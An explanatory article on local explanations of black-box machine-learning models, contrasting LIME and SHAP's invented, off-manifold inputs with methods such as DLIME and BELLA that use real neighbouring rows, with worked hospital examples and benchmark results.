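# Explaining a model's prediction with real training neighbours, and the problem of sparse data

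## What a local explanation is computed from, and why invented inputs can mislead

A local explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave its output for one input, such as why it gave a loan applicant a low score or classed a patient as high-risk. People mostly want these explanations for black-box models, whose outputs anyone with access can read but whose inner workings are too complex to follow. A neural network is a black box, and so is a forest of several hundred decision trees, although each tree is easy to read.

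Most of the common methods do not examine the model's inner workings. They feed the model inputs that resemble the target, which is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and summarise how the output changes as the features (the columns of the data table) change. The best-known methods invent these inputs. An invented input can describe a case that could not occur, and the model's output for such a case may have little to do with its output for any real person. A smaller family of methods therefore uses real rows of data, but there may be very few of them near a given target.

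Suppose a hospital has a black-box model that estimates a patient's risk of stroke from age, systolic blood pressure (the peak as the heart beats) and diastolic blood pressure (the low point between beats).

| Patient | Age | Systolic | Diastolic | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the target) | 62 | 168 | 112 | 0.44 |
| B | 58 | 160 | 106 | 0.37 |
| C | 35 | 108 | 68 | 0.03 |

A doctor wants to know why A's risk is 0.44. One common kind of answer is a surrogate, a simple model, usually linear, fitted to imitate the black-box model near the target. For patient A it might be

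$$g = 0.44 + 0.006\,(\text{age} - 62) + 0.005\,(\text{systolic} - 168) + 0.001\,(\text{diastolic} - 112).$$

The coefficients are the explanation. Around patient A, the formula adds 0.05 to the risk for every ten points of systolic pressure and 0.01 for every ten points of diastolic pressure. For patient B, A's formula gives 0.37, the same as the model. For patient C, it gives about −0.07, which is not a valid probability. This is a problem only if someone uses A's explanation for C. Fidelity, how closely a surrogate reproduces the black-box model's outputs, is therefore meaningful only together with the set of points on which it was measured. The coefficients also depend on the neighbourhood, the (possibly weighted) set of data points from which the explanation is computed.

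### How LIME and SHAP build a neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which most later work either extends or criticizes. "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any model. LIME first creates synthetic perturbations, which are invented inputs made by changing the target's feature values or mixing values from different rows. For a text, it deletes words at random, and for an image, it greys out patches. For tables of numbers, it usually draws new values from a normal distribution fitted to the training data, then sorts each feature's values into four bands (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023, *Explaining any black box model using real data*). It draws each feature independently of the others, which *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) highlights and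 which causes much of the trouble with invented inputs.

LIME then runs the black-box model $f$ on every invented input $z$ and keeps the output $f(z)$ as that input's label. Next it weights each input by its closeness to the target $x$, using

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is a width that the user sets. With $\sigma = 1$, an input at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78, one at distance 1 gets 0.37, and one at distance 2 gets 0.02, so distant inputs hardly count. The last step is to find the simple model $g$ that solves

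$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

Here $G$ is the family of candidate surrogates and $z'$ is a simplified description of $z$, such as a list of which words are present. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a weighted squared error that penalizes disagreement with the black-box model near the target. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any linear model with more than $K$ non-zero weights. Solving this exactly would take too much computation, so the algorithm first picks $K$ features with the lasso, a regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then sets their weights by ordinary least squares. The user sees a short list of these features. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the list shows sneezing and headache as evidence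 for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

LIME can invent as many inputs as it needs, and computing an explanation from them is fast. With 5,000 invented inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a forest of 1,000 trees in less than three seconds on a laptop. They also suggest showing users the surrogate's fidelity to the model. But LIME measures that fidelity on the invented inputs, so a high score may reflect agreement in a region that contains no real patients.

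SHAP, the other standard method, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The features are the team, and the earnings are the difference between the target's prediction and the average prediction. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

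where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output to expect when one knows only the target's values for the features in $S$. The sum amounts to revealing the target's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the jump that feature $i$ causes. The difficulty is $v(S)$, because most models cannot run on half a row. Lundberg and Lee define it as an average over the unknown features given the known ones, and then, to make it computable, assume that the features are independent. In practice this means filling the gaps with values from other rows, whatever the known values are. Keep A's diastolic pressure of 112, take the rest from C, and the model receives a 35-year-old with a blood pressure of 108 over 112. No such person can exist, since the peak cannot be lower than the trough. The model returns a number all the same, and that number goes into A's explanation.

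### The data manifold

Real data seldom fill the space of possible inputs. The region they occupy, called the data manifold, is often much thinner than the whole space. An input outside this region is off-manifold, and the model had no training data there. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise for $n$ features that all arise from a smaller number $d$ of hidden causes, with a little noise. A realistic row can then vary in only $d$ directions, and the features obey $n - d$ constraints of the form $\Psi_k(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = 0$. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives a simple example, a table in which the third column is the product of the first two. Every real row satisfies $X_3 - X_1X_2 = 0$, and changing only one column almost always breaks this rule.

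*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) gives examples of what mixing values from different records can produce, including patients whose systolic pressure is below their diastolic, patients whose minimum oxygen saturation is above their average, and people who graduated from high school before they were born. These cases are easy to spot, but the paper's example of body measurements is harder to detect. Shuffling real people's hip and waist sizes against each other pairs each person's waist with somebody else's hips. Every number is still an ordinary human measurement, so checking the range of each column would reveal no problem, yet many of the pairs match no likely physique. Shuffling Boston housing data similarly produces districts with both a high crime rate and a large share of big residential lots, although in the real data at least one of the two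 is always near its usual value.

Training fixed the model's outputs only where there were data, so its output for such a row depends on the kind of model and on accidents of fitting. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this "extrapolation, not interpretation". *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) identifies it as a significant source of error in importance scores computed by shuffling columns, and adds that the exact bias depends on the learning method.

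An experiment in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the distortion can be. They trained several models on the Boston housing data, where the average house value is about 22.5 (in thousands of dollars), and applied SHAP. Of the three models they kept, a linear regression with terms for pairs of features explained the most variance on test data, about 92%. For one house with a market value of 8.8 and a value of 6.0 predicted by this model, SHAP credited the property-tax rate with +448. SHAP computed that figure from the model's outputs for mixed rows, including one output of about −1,000, which is a price of minus $1 million.

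The effect was far weaker in the other two models. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot output a price outside the range it was trained on, however odd the row. Borgonovo and colleagues also report a low overall impact for the neural network, although a global importance score for one feature, access to highways, was still about 300% higher with free shuffling than with shuffling that respects the data. SHAP explanations therefore don't always involve absurd numbers, but sensible-looking outputs don't guarantee that an explanation is reliable. The reason is easiest to see in a picture.

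### Two models that agree on every real case

Björklund and colleagues draw a data set with two features in which all points lie near one of two horizontal lines, $x_2 = +1$ and $x_2 = -1$, with none in the space between. They show two decision boundaries for a classifier that separate the two classes equally well on the data and differ only where there are no points.

As an illustration, with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose the class changes from negative to positive at $x_1 = 1$ on the upper line and at $x_1 = -1$ on the lower line. Any accurate boundary has to cross the lines at those two points, but the training data don't determine its path between them. Model 1's boundary turns sideways just under the upper line, at $x_2 = 0.9$. Model 2's boundary comes straight down from the upper line and turns just above the lower one, at $x_2 = -0.9$.

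The target $(0.5, 1)$ lies on the upper line, and both models classify it as negative. Suppose a surrogate is fitted to invented points sampled around it in all directions. Under model 1, a drop of slightly more than 0.1 in $x_2$ flips the class, while $x_1$ has to rise by 0.5 to do the same, so the surrogate makes $x_2$ the important feature. Under model 2, the class flips as $x_1$ rises past 1, and a drop in $x_2$ has no effect until the point has almost reached the lower line, so the surrogate makes $x_1$ the important feature. For a target on the lower line, the roles swap. The two models get opposite explanations even though no test on real data could distinguish them.

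Björklund and colleagues accept that each explanation is accurate for its own model, but they ask how relevant it is to a user who will never meet a case from the empty region.

In the table whose third column is the product of the first two, adding $c\,(X_3 - X_1X_2)$ to any model $f$ leaves its output on every real row unchanged, whatever the value of $c$, because the bracket is zero there. Off the manifold, the outputs can change by any amount, and explanations computed from mixed rows change with them. Frye and colleagues generalise this by showing that any of the $n - d$ constraints can be added to any of the model's $n$ inputs. Every model therefore belongs to a large family of models that give the same outputs on the data but can receive different explanations when these are computed from points off the manifold.

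The smallest case is a running example from Mase and colleagues. It has three yes-or-no features, the combination $(1, 1, 0)$ cannot occur, and the model is $f = x_1x_2(1 - x_3)$, which equals 1 at that combination and 0 elsewhere. The output is 0 for every row that can exist, so there is no difference to explain. SHAP still assigns credit if we apply its mixing to the target $(0, 0, 0)$, with the seven possible rows as the source of fill-in values. When only $x_3 = 0$ is known, taking the other two values from the row $(1, 1, 1)$ produces the impossible combination, so $v(\{3\}) = 1/7$, while every other $v(S)$ is 0. The formula then gives $x_3$ a credit of $+1/21$ and the other two features $-1/42$ each. These credits sum to zero, as they should, but each comes from a case that cannot happen.

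People have exploited this freedom to make a model that is biased on real cases look fair in LIME and SHAP explanations.

Usually nobody can say how often explanations come out wrong without tampering, because the right explanation is unknown. Frye and colleagues built a test in which it is known. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features are noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features cluster around the opposite value, which makes those points outliers. A detector trained on the data found the outliers with 100% accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if the first five features did not receive the five largest Shapley values. With mixed rows, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because mixing rows from the two clusters creates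 outliers, which the detector then flags. The error rate was much lower when they filled the gaps from the true distribution of the data. The test favours this alternative, since nobody has the true distribution to draw from outside a synthetic data set.

### Using only real rows

Björklund and colleagues propose computing explanations from real inputs instead of invented ones. They run the black-box model on each row of a table of real data, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and store the pairs $(x_i, f(x_i))$. They then choose a neighbourhood for the target from these pairs and compute the explanation from it, for instance by fitting a linear surrogate. Their method, SLISE, chooses the rows by how well a single linear model through the target can match the black-box model's outputs on them.

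The labels are the model's own predictions, not the true outcomes. If patient B had a stroke although the model predicted a risk of 0.37, the label is still 0.37, because the aim is to explain the model, including its mistakes. The rows therefore need no known outcomes and need not be the training data, so a hospital could use last month's patients. It could also restrict the rows to answer a narrower question. When Björklund and colleagues explain why a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 2, they get one answer from a set that covers all the digits and another from a set with only 2s and 3s, which contrasts just those two.

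Using real cases helps most where the constraints on the data are hard to write down. One of their data sets describes jets, the sprays of particles that follow a collision of protons, and the model has to decide whether a quark or a gluon started each jet. A jet with randomly altered values may violate the conservation of energy. Inventing realistic jets would require building the physics into the sampler or training another model to generate them, and that model would need explaining too. The jets in the data set come from simulated collisions that follow the laws of physics, so they obey the constraints without anybody listing them. Inventing rows and discarding the impossible ones may not work either, because Mase and colleagues consider it exceedingly difficult to tell from a sample which inputs are possible. Their method, cohort Shapley, keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the mixed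 rows with averages over real cases similar to the target. Other researchers train generators to produce realistic fill-in values, which makes the explanation depend on a second model.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, formalise the proposal by defining a feature's score as a valid explanation only if it is computed from the unmodified data set and supported by the underlying distribution. LIME and SHAP in its usual form do not meet this condition. A version of SHAP that retrains the model on every subset of the features would meet it, but would require $2^d$ models for $d$ features.

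In the two-line picture, explanations computed from real rows are the same for both models, because the two models' labels match on every real row. But the real rows near a target on the upper line all have $x_2$ close to 1, so they contain almost no information about what a change in $x_2$ would do. A coefficient near zero for $x_2$ would then reflect missing evidence, and a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

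### Explaining the model or explaining the data

The most serious objection is that a model's behaviour away from the data is a real property of the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this argument in causal terms. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, so finding out what one input contributes requires setting it by hand and leaving the others unchanged, whether or not the resulting combination would ever occur in reality. The paper distinguishes a person's true features from the values entered into the program. A patient's age and blood pressure may be related, but the program takes them as separate inputs.

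Their example has two yes-or-no features that always agree, with $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each occurring half the time, and a model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ that ignores the second feature. The target is $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1 against an average of 1/2. If the calculation uses only combinations found in the data, learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$ too, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. The Shapley formula then gives each feature 1/4, so the feature the model ignores gets half the credit. If the calculation mixes feature values freely, learning $x_2$ changes nothing, and the credits are 1/2 and 0, which matches how the model works. A linear surrogate fitted to real rows has a similar weakness, because any weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, and the data can't show that the right weights are 1 and 0.

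The objection matters in practice when inputs shift. A model trained on one hospital's patients may be used at a clinic with different patients, or a pressure cuff may start to read low, and the model then begins to receive off-manifold rows in real use. Ribeiro and colleagues were concerned with this kind of problem from the start. They explained a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, and LIME's list for one post included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Posts with random words removed are unrealistic, but removing the words exposed a dependence that would make the classifier useless on text from anywhere else. Mase and colleagues concede that there could be good uses for inputs that are possible but so far unobserved.

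Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the two camps are answering different questions. They first trained a logistic regression on loan data to predict default, ranked the features for each applicant, and reset up to ten of the top-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from free mixing than when it came from averages that respect correlations. In a second experiment, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The ranking that respects correlations recovered more of the 40 genes, because the fitted model had kept some members of each correlated group and dropped others that were just as informative. A rejected applicant needs an explanation that is true to the model because they want to know what this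 bank's model does, while a biologist hardly cares about the particular model and wants an explanation that is true to the data.

The distinction is sound, and recent papers such as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still frame the choice in these terms. But the loan experiment is weaker support for free mixing than it appears. It measures how the model's output changes after someone overwrites features, which is also what free mixing does. The log odds in a logistic regression are also linear in the features, so the model extrapolates along a straight line and unrealistic rows cannot produce unexpected results. They could in the Boston regression, because it included products of features.

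The remaining disagreement is about which question people usually want an explanation to answer. Chen and colleagues think that being true to the model is best for most uses of explanation. Li and Ting accept that LIME and the usual SHAP have a different aim, which is to describe the model's behaviour across the whole input space. But they think this aim has few practical applications, since most users want to know how a model behaves on the kind of data it was built for. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) is one attempt to combine the two approaches. It keeps the causal reading, in which one sets a feature by hand, but evaluates the model only at inputs on the manifold.

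Even someone who wants an explanation to be faithful to the model has reason to doubt random mixing. Frye and colleagues call it uncontrolled because it averages over whatever combinations arise, most of which match no shift that anyone expects. If the hospital worries about a cuff that reads 30 points low, it can take real patients, subtract 30 from their pressures and look at the outputs. This test deliberately leaves the manifold in a known direction. Patient A has an ordinary cuff and a possible blood pressure, so the relevant comparisons for the doctor's question are with other people who could walk into the clinic.

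## Choosing neighbours by distance

The most direct way to find people who resemble patient A is to define a distance between rows, sort the table by distance from A and keep the nearest rows. Defining the distance takes several decisions that people often leave to a software default, and any of them can change which patients are selected and therefore change the explanation.

### Which rows to draw on

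Most methods use the rows the model was trained on. *MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), for example, fits a linear surrogate to a subset of the training data. Training rows show where the model had evidence, but flexible models partly memorise them. A random forest's prediction for a patient in its training data tends to be closer to that patient's recorded outcome than its prediction for a similar new patient would be. Held-out rows avoid this problem, but there are fewer of them because people usually hold out only a tenth or a fifth of a table.

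*Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025) deals with a model of frost events. It groups the validation set into clusters of about ten rows and uses the most central row of each cluster to guide its perturbations, so that they follow the observed data. It then discards every neighbour whose predicted class differs from the target's. This suits the paper's purpose of checking whether an explanation stays stable under small changes. It would be a mistake to apply the filter before fitting a surrogate to a classifier, because the surrogate needs rows from the other side of the boundary to capture what changes the class.

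### Scaling, and features of different kinds

Distances in raw units are close to meaningless. If the hospital's table includes white-cell counts per microlitre, ordinary differences of a few thousand drown out every difference in age. The usual remedy is to divide each feature by some measure of its spread, such as the standard deviation, the full range from minimum to maximum, or the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values). Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, simulated how far apart two random rows lie, on average, after each kind of scaling. With 500 rows they found:

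| Shape of the feature | Standard deviation | Range | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.13 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Uniform | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Skewed | 0.77 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Two-peaked | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A two-peaked feature contributes about five times as much to the total distance as a skewed one after range scaling, but only a third as much after interquartile scaling. Skewed features are common in practice (hospital bills, wages, liver enzymes), and a single extreme value can stretch the range so far that everyone else looks alike on that feature. Dividing by the standard deviation balances the features best, though it still gives skewed features too little weight.

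Categories are harder, because two patients either share a blood group or they don't. The standard tool for mixed tables is Gower's distance, which adds range-scaled differences for the numerical features to a penalty of 1 for each category that doesn't match:

$$d(x,z) = \sum_{j\ \text{numerical}} \frac{|x_j - z_j|}{\text{range}_j} \;+\; \sum_{j\ \text{categorical}} \mathbf{1}[x_j \neq z_j].$$

Software often divides the sum by the number of features, which doesn't affect the ranking. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) points out that a categorical feature always contributes either the minimum or the maximum, so it tends to outweigh numeric features.

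The three patients from the earlier table show how misleading this can be. Suppose that ages in the hospital's data span 80 years, systolic pressures 130 points and diastolic pressures 90. On those three features, A is 0.18 from B, who is a near match, and 1.29 from C, who is much younger and has far lower blood pressure. If smoking is added as a feature and B is the only smoker, B's distance from A rises to 1.18, almost the same as C's. If A also shares a blood group with C but not with B, C becomes A's nearest neighbour.

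Van de Velden and colleagues correct for this by dividing each feature's contribution by its average over all pairs of rows:

$$d(x,z) = \sum_j w_j\,\delta_j(x,z), \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{E[\delta_j]}.$$

A range-scaled normal feature then gets a weight of about 5.3 (1 divided by 0.19), and a yes-or-no feature that splits the patients evenly gets a weight of 2. With both mismatches, B is now 4.9 from A and C is 6.8 away, so the order is sensible again. The correction can overshoot for rare categories. If 5% of patients have some diagnosis, two random patients differ on it only 9.5% of the time, so its weight is 10.5. A mismatch on that diagnosis then counts for more than the largest possible difference in blood pressure. Whether it should depends on the problem. Van de Velden and colleagues don't claim that their weights are optimal, but offer them as a neutral starting point for when nobody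 knows which features matter.

Two refinements account for relations between features. Systolic and diastolic pressure rise and fall together, so a plain sum counts much the same difference twice. Rotating the numerical features to their principal components (uncorrelated combinations of the originals) and standardising those removes the double counting, and gives more weight to differences that go against the usual relationship. For categorical features, two values can be treated as similar if they occur with similar values of the other features. Suppose 80% of cardiology patients are over 60, against 70% of neurology patients and 5% of maternity patients. The distance between two departments is the difference between their percentages, so cardiology is 0.10 from neurology and 0.75 from maternity. But if a categorical feature is unrelated to the other features, the distance between any two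 of its values is zero, and it has no effect on the neighbourhood search even if the black-box model relies on it heavily.

### Measuring inside the network

None of these distances depends on the model, so patient A would keep the same neighbours if the hospital switched to a different model. Neural networks allow an alternative, which the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) traces to Caruana and colleagues. A network turns its input into successive lists of numbers, one per hidden layer, and computes its output from the last list. Measuring distance between patients' lists instead of their raw rows makes two patients neighbours if the network represents them similarly.

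In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) applied a series of minimal tests to both approaches. In one, they ranked the training rows by similarity to a target, once with a trained network and once with a network of random weights. A similarity measure that reflects the model should give two different rankings. Raw-feature distance gives the same ranking both times, so it fails. Distance in the last hidden layer passed, but distance across all the hidden layers joined into one list failed, so using the network's hidden layers doesn't guarantee a pass.

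They also checked whether the most similar training row belongs to the class the model predicted. It did in about 62% of cases when Euclidean distance was measured on raw features, and in 88% when it was measured in the last layer. For a harder test, they randomly merged the original classes into two big ones, trained a network on those, and checked whether the nearest row came from the same original class. The last layer scored 63% and raw features 64%. A network can learn to separate two big classes without keeping their subdivisions apart in its last layer. In the hospital, A's neighbours would then share A's risk but might have it for different reasons; one could be a young patient with a clotting disorder, for example. Cosine similarity of loss gradients did best on both tests (99.6% and 75%). It treats two rows as similar if training on either would push the network's parameters in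 the same direction.

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, compared layers. For each of 1,000 test images, they found the nearest training image in each layer and checked whether its label matched the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, agreement rose from 33% in the first layer to 88% in the last. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rose from 96% to 99.8%.

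Yadav and Chaudhuri then removed the nearest images from the training set, retrained the network and checked whether its predictions changed. On MNIST at most 1% changed. On CIFAR-10 about a fifth changed, almost regardless of how many neighbours they removed (21% after removing one, 19% after removing twenty). They suggest that the remaining images hold enough information to replace the missing ones. The nearly constant rate also suggests that retraining alone changes many predictions. Retraining with nothing removed would settle the question, but they report no such run. Under either explanation, last-layer neighbours are poor evidence that a prediction depended on those particular cases, though they are good evidence of which cases the network treats alike.

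The last layer isn't always the right one for measuring distance. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (2020) suggests that low-level similarity may matter more to a doctor looking for anomalies in medical data, and high-level similarity to someone classifying scenes. It also warns that people may judge similarity differently from the network. *NObSP* (2026) compares rows by contribution vectors, which describe how the network builds up its output for the predicted class, so neighbours are cases whose predictions arise in a similar way. *LioNets* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022) works in a hidden layer, but its neighbours are again invented. It generates new points in the next-to-last layer and trains a decoder to turn them back into inputs.

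Measuring distance in a network's hidden layers works well for explanations that show the user similar cases. It works less well for linear surrogates, because rows that are close in the last layer can be far apart in input features such as age and blood pressure, and a linear fit in those features is then no longer local. It also requires access to the network, and some models, such as random forests, have no hidden layers. DLIME and BELLA, the two best-known methods that fit a surrogate to distance-based neighbours, both measure distance using the input features.

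### DLIME: one cluster as the neighbourhood

Running LIME twice on the same patient can produce two different explanations, because it draws its inputs at random. Deterministic LIME, or *DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019), aims to fix this by replacing the random draws with a cluster of training rows.

DLIME begins by treating every training row as its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The merges form a tree in which the height of each join shows how far apart the two clusters were. A large vertical gap between joins means that the clusters below it are well separated, so DLIME cuts the tree at the largest gap, and the branches below the cut become the clusters. To place a new target, it finds the nearest training row by Euclidean distance and assigns the target to that row's cluster. Zafar and Khan used one neighbour (k = 1) because using more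 made no difference. Finally, DLIME fits a linear regression to all the rows in the cluster, and the coefficients are the explanation.

Nothing in this procedure is random, so DLIME always selects the same features for a given prediction. The variation between runs was measured by Jaccard distance, which is the share of features, out of all those in either of two explanations, that the two don't have in common. Over ten runs, the distance was always zero for DLIME and ranged from 9% to 58% for LIME, depending on the data set and model. A method that always named the first five columns of the table would also score zero, and the result doesn't show whether the explanation would change with a slightly different sample of patients.

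The number of clusters is a bigger concern. In the three medical data sets of the 2019 paper, the largest gap always gave two clusters, so the average "local" neighbourhood was half the training data. Anwar and colleagues object that rows in such a cluster can be close on some features and far apart on others, so the model need not behave the same way across them. A wide cluster can also have too few rows. The hepatitis data had 80 usable patients and 20 features. With 80% of the patients used for training, two clusters hold an average of 32 patients each, or fewer than two per coefficient.

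Zafar and Khan (2021), in *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability*, asked whether the clustering is necessary or one could just take the 50 nearest rows. To score the explanations, they trained a logistic regression on each data set and treated it as the true model. They then computed the cosine similarity between its coefficients and those of the explanation, where 1 means that the two coefficient vectors point in the same direction.

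| Data set | Features | DLIME | 50 nearest rows | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic I | 3 | 0.727 | 0.336 | 0.694 |
| Synthetic II | 10 | 0.616 | 0.056 | 0.602 |
| Synthetic III | 3 | 0.774 | 0.569 | 0.998 |
| Synthetic IV | 3 | 0.890 | 0.301 | 0.842 |
| Synthetic V | 9 | 0.366 | 0.390 | 0.366 |
| Synthetic VI | 20 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.297 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.512 |
| Hepatitis | 20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
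| Liver | 11 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.462 |
| Thyroid | 21 | 0.150 | 0.181 | 0.150 |
| Pen digits | 16 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.189 |
| Cardiography | 23 | 0.129 | 0.118 | 0.209 |

DLIME does better than using the 50 nearest rows seven times, does equally well three times and does worse twice. Zafar and Khan conclude that clustering is a required step. But DLIME's large advantages are all on synthetic data. On the six real data sets, the biggest difference in either direction is 0.06, and on two of them the scores are identical to three decimals.

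The benchmark also biases the comparison towards explanations fitted to more of the data, because a logistic regression applies the same coefficients to every patient. An explanation that captures how a neural network behaves near one unusual patient will score badly if that behaviour departs from the overall trend, while a fit to half the data will tend to reproduce the trend and score well. The synthetic sets have 500 rows each, so a cluster can hold several times as many rows as the 50 nearest neighbours, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of clustering from that of using more data. Comparing each cluster with an equal number of nearest neighbours would have separated the two effects.

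### BELLA: letting the fit decide the size

Methods that use a fixed number of neighbours or a fixed set of clusters choose each target's neighbourhood without checking how well a surrogate fits there. Anwar and colleagues argue that no single size suits all targets, because too large a neighbourhood hides the model's local detail and too small a one picks up accidental fluctuations. *BELLA* (Black-box model Explanations by Local Linear Approximations; Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2025) chooses the size separately for each target. It explains models that predict a number and can also build counterfactuals from real rows.

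BELLA standardises the numerical features and sorts all rows by their distance from the target. The distance is a sum of absolute differences for numerical features, a 0-or-1 mismatch for yes-or-no features, and the co-occurrence measure from the hospital-ward example for other categories. With $p$ features, BELLA starts from the nearest $2p$ rows, because the regression coefficients become unreliable with fewer. It fits a surrogate to these rows, then repeatedly enlarges the neighbourhood and refits until it has used the whole table. Radulovic and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood in steps of 10% in their experiments.

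To compare sizes they use a measure of agreement between the surrogate's outputs $\hat y_i$ and the black-box model's outputs $y_i$ on the $n$ rows of the neighbourhood:

$$\Re = 1 - \frac{\delta}{\mu}, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\hat y_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(\hat y_j - y_i)^2.$$

Here $\delta$ is the ordinary mean squared error, and $\mu$ is the error that would result from matching predictions to rows at random. A perfect surrogate scores 1 and a useless one 0. BELLA keeps the size with the highest lower confidence bound, which is

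$$\Re_{\text{low}} = 1 - \frac{\delta + t\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}}{\mu},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the squared errors and $t$ is a factor close to 2. To take invented numbers, suppose that 25 rows give an error of 0.10 and a $\sigma$ of 0.25, both as fractions of $\mu$. The lower bound is 0.80. If 400 rows give a larger error of 0.14 and a $\sigma$ of 0.30, the bound is 0.83, and the bigger neighbourhood wins although its surrogate fits worse.

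Radulovic and colleagues want wider neighbourhoods to score better because they think an explanation that applies to many people is more useful than one that applies to a single person. But width also improves the score in a way they don't discuss. A larger neighbourhood takes in more varied outputs, so $\mu$ rises too. A surrogate that is off by the same amount everywhere therefore scores better in a neighbourhood where the outputs vary more. The target has no special weight in the calculation, so the surrogate can fit the target's own prediction poorly as long as the average fit is good.

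To fit the surrogate, BELLA first drops features that the other features predict closely (a variance inflation factor of 10 or more, which means an $R^2$ of at least 0.9). It then selects among the rest with the lasso and refits the selected features by ordinary least squares, as LIME does. In one example, a phone company's model values a customer at $551. BELLA's equation gives about $557 from four features, and the same equation applies to 476 other customers.

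The first stage can leave a feature out of an explanation even though the model uses it. If two columns nearly duplicate each other, each predicts the other, and the published pseudocode would drop both. This may partly explain a puzzling result in the paper's check on a known model. When Radulovic and colleagues used BELLA to explain a plain linear regression, which has the same coefficients everywhere, BELLA recovered on average only 85% of the five most important features.

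### The twelve-dataset comparison

Radulovic and colleagues compared BELLA with LIME, SHAP and MAPLE (a method that finds its neighbours with a random forest) on twelve data sets with between 167 and 21,262 rows. These are the averages when the black-box model was a neural network:

| | LIME | SHAP | MAPLE | BELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error against the model, normalised (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
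| Share of the training data covered | 3.8% | 0% | 24.6% | 49.5% |
| Robustness across the 5 nearest targets (1 is best) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

SHAP has zero error by definition because its credits always add up to the target's exact prediction. For the same reason, its explanation applies only to that target. MAPLE had a lower error than BELLA on all twelve data sets. When BELLA and LIME used the same number of features, BELLA had a lower error on eleven data sets and tied on the other. The results were similar when a random forest replaced the neural network.

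BELLA's lead on coverage comes partly from how coverage is defined. Radulovic and colleagues count the rows used in the fit for BELLA, the rows with a weight above zero for MAPLE, and the rows within the value ranges shown in the explanation for LIME. None of these counts requires the explanation to be accurate for the rows counted, so they measure how widely a method applies its explanation, not how many cases the explanation holds for within a stated error.

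The robustness score compares the coefficients for one target with those for nearby targets. Widening the neighbourhood raises this score too. When the neighbourhoods of two nearby patients each include half the table, the neighbourhoods will share most of their rows, so the patients' surrogates can hardly differ much.

On the Wind data set, which has 6,574 rows and 14 features, BELLA chose all of the training data as the neighbourhood for every test target. The explanation is then a single global linear model, which makes high robustness almost automatic. The robustness score was 0.99, and it probably fell short of 1 because the lasso's cross-validation splits the rows in order of their distance from the target.

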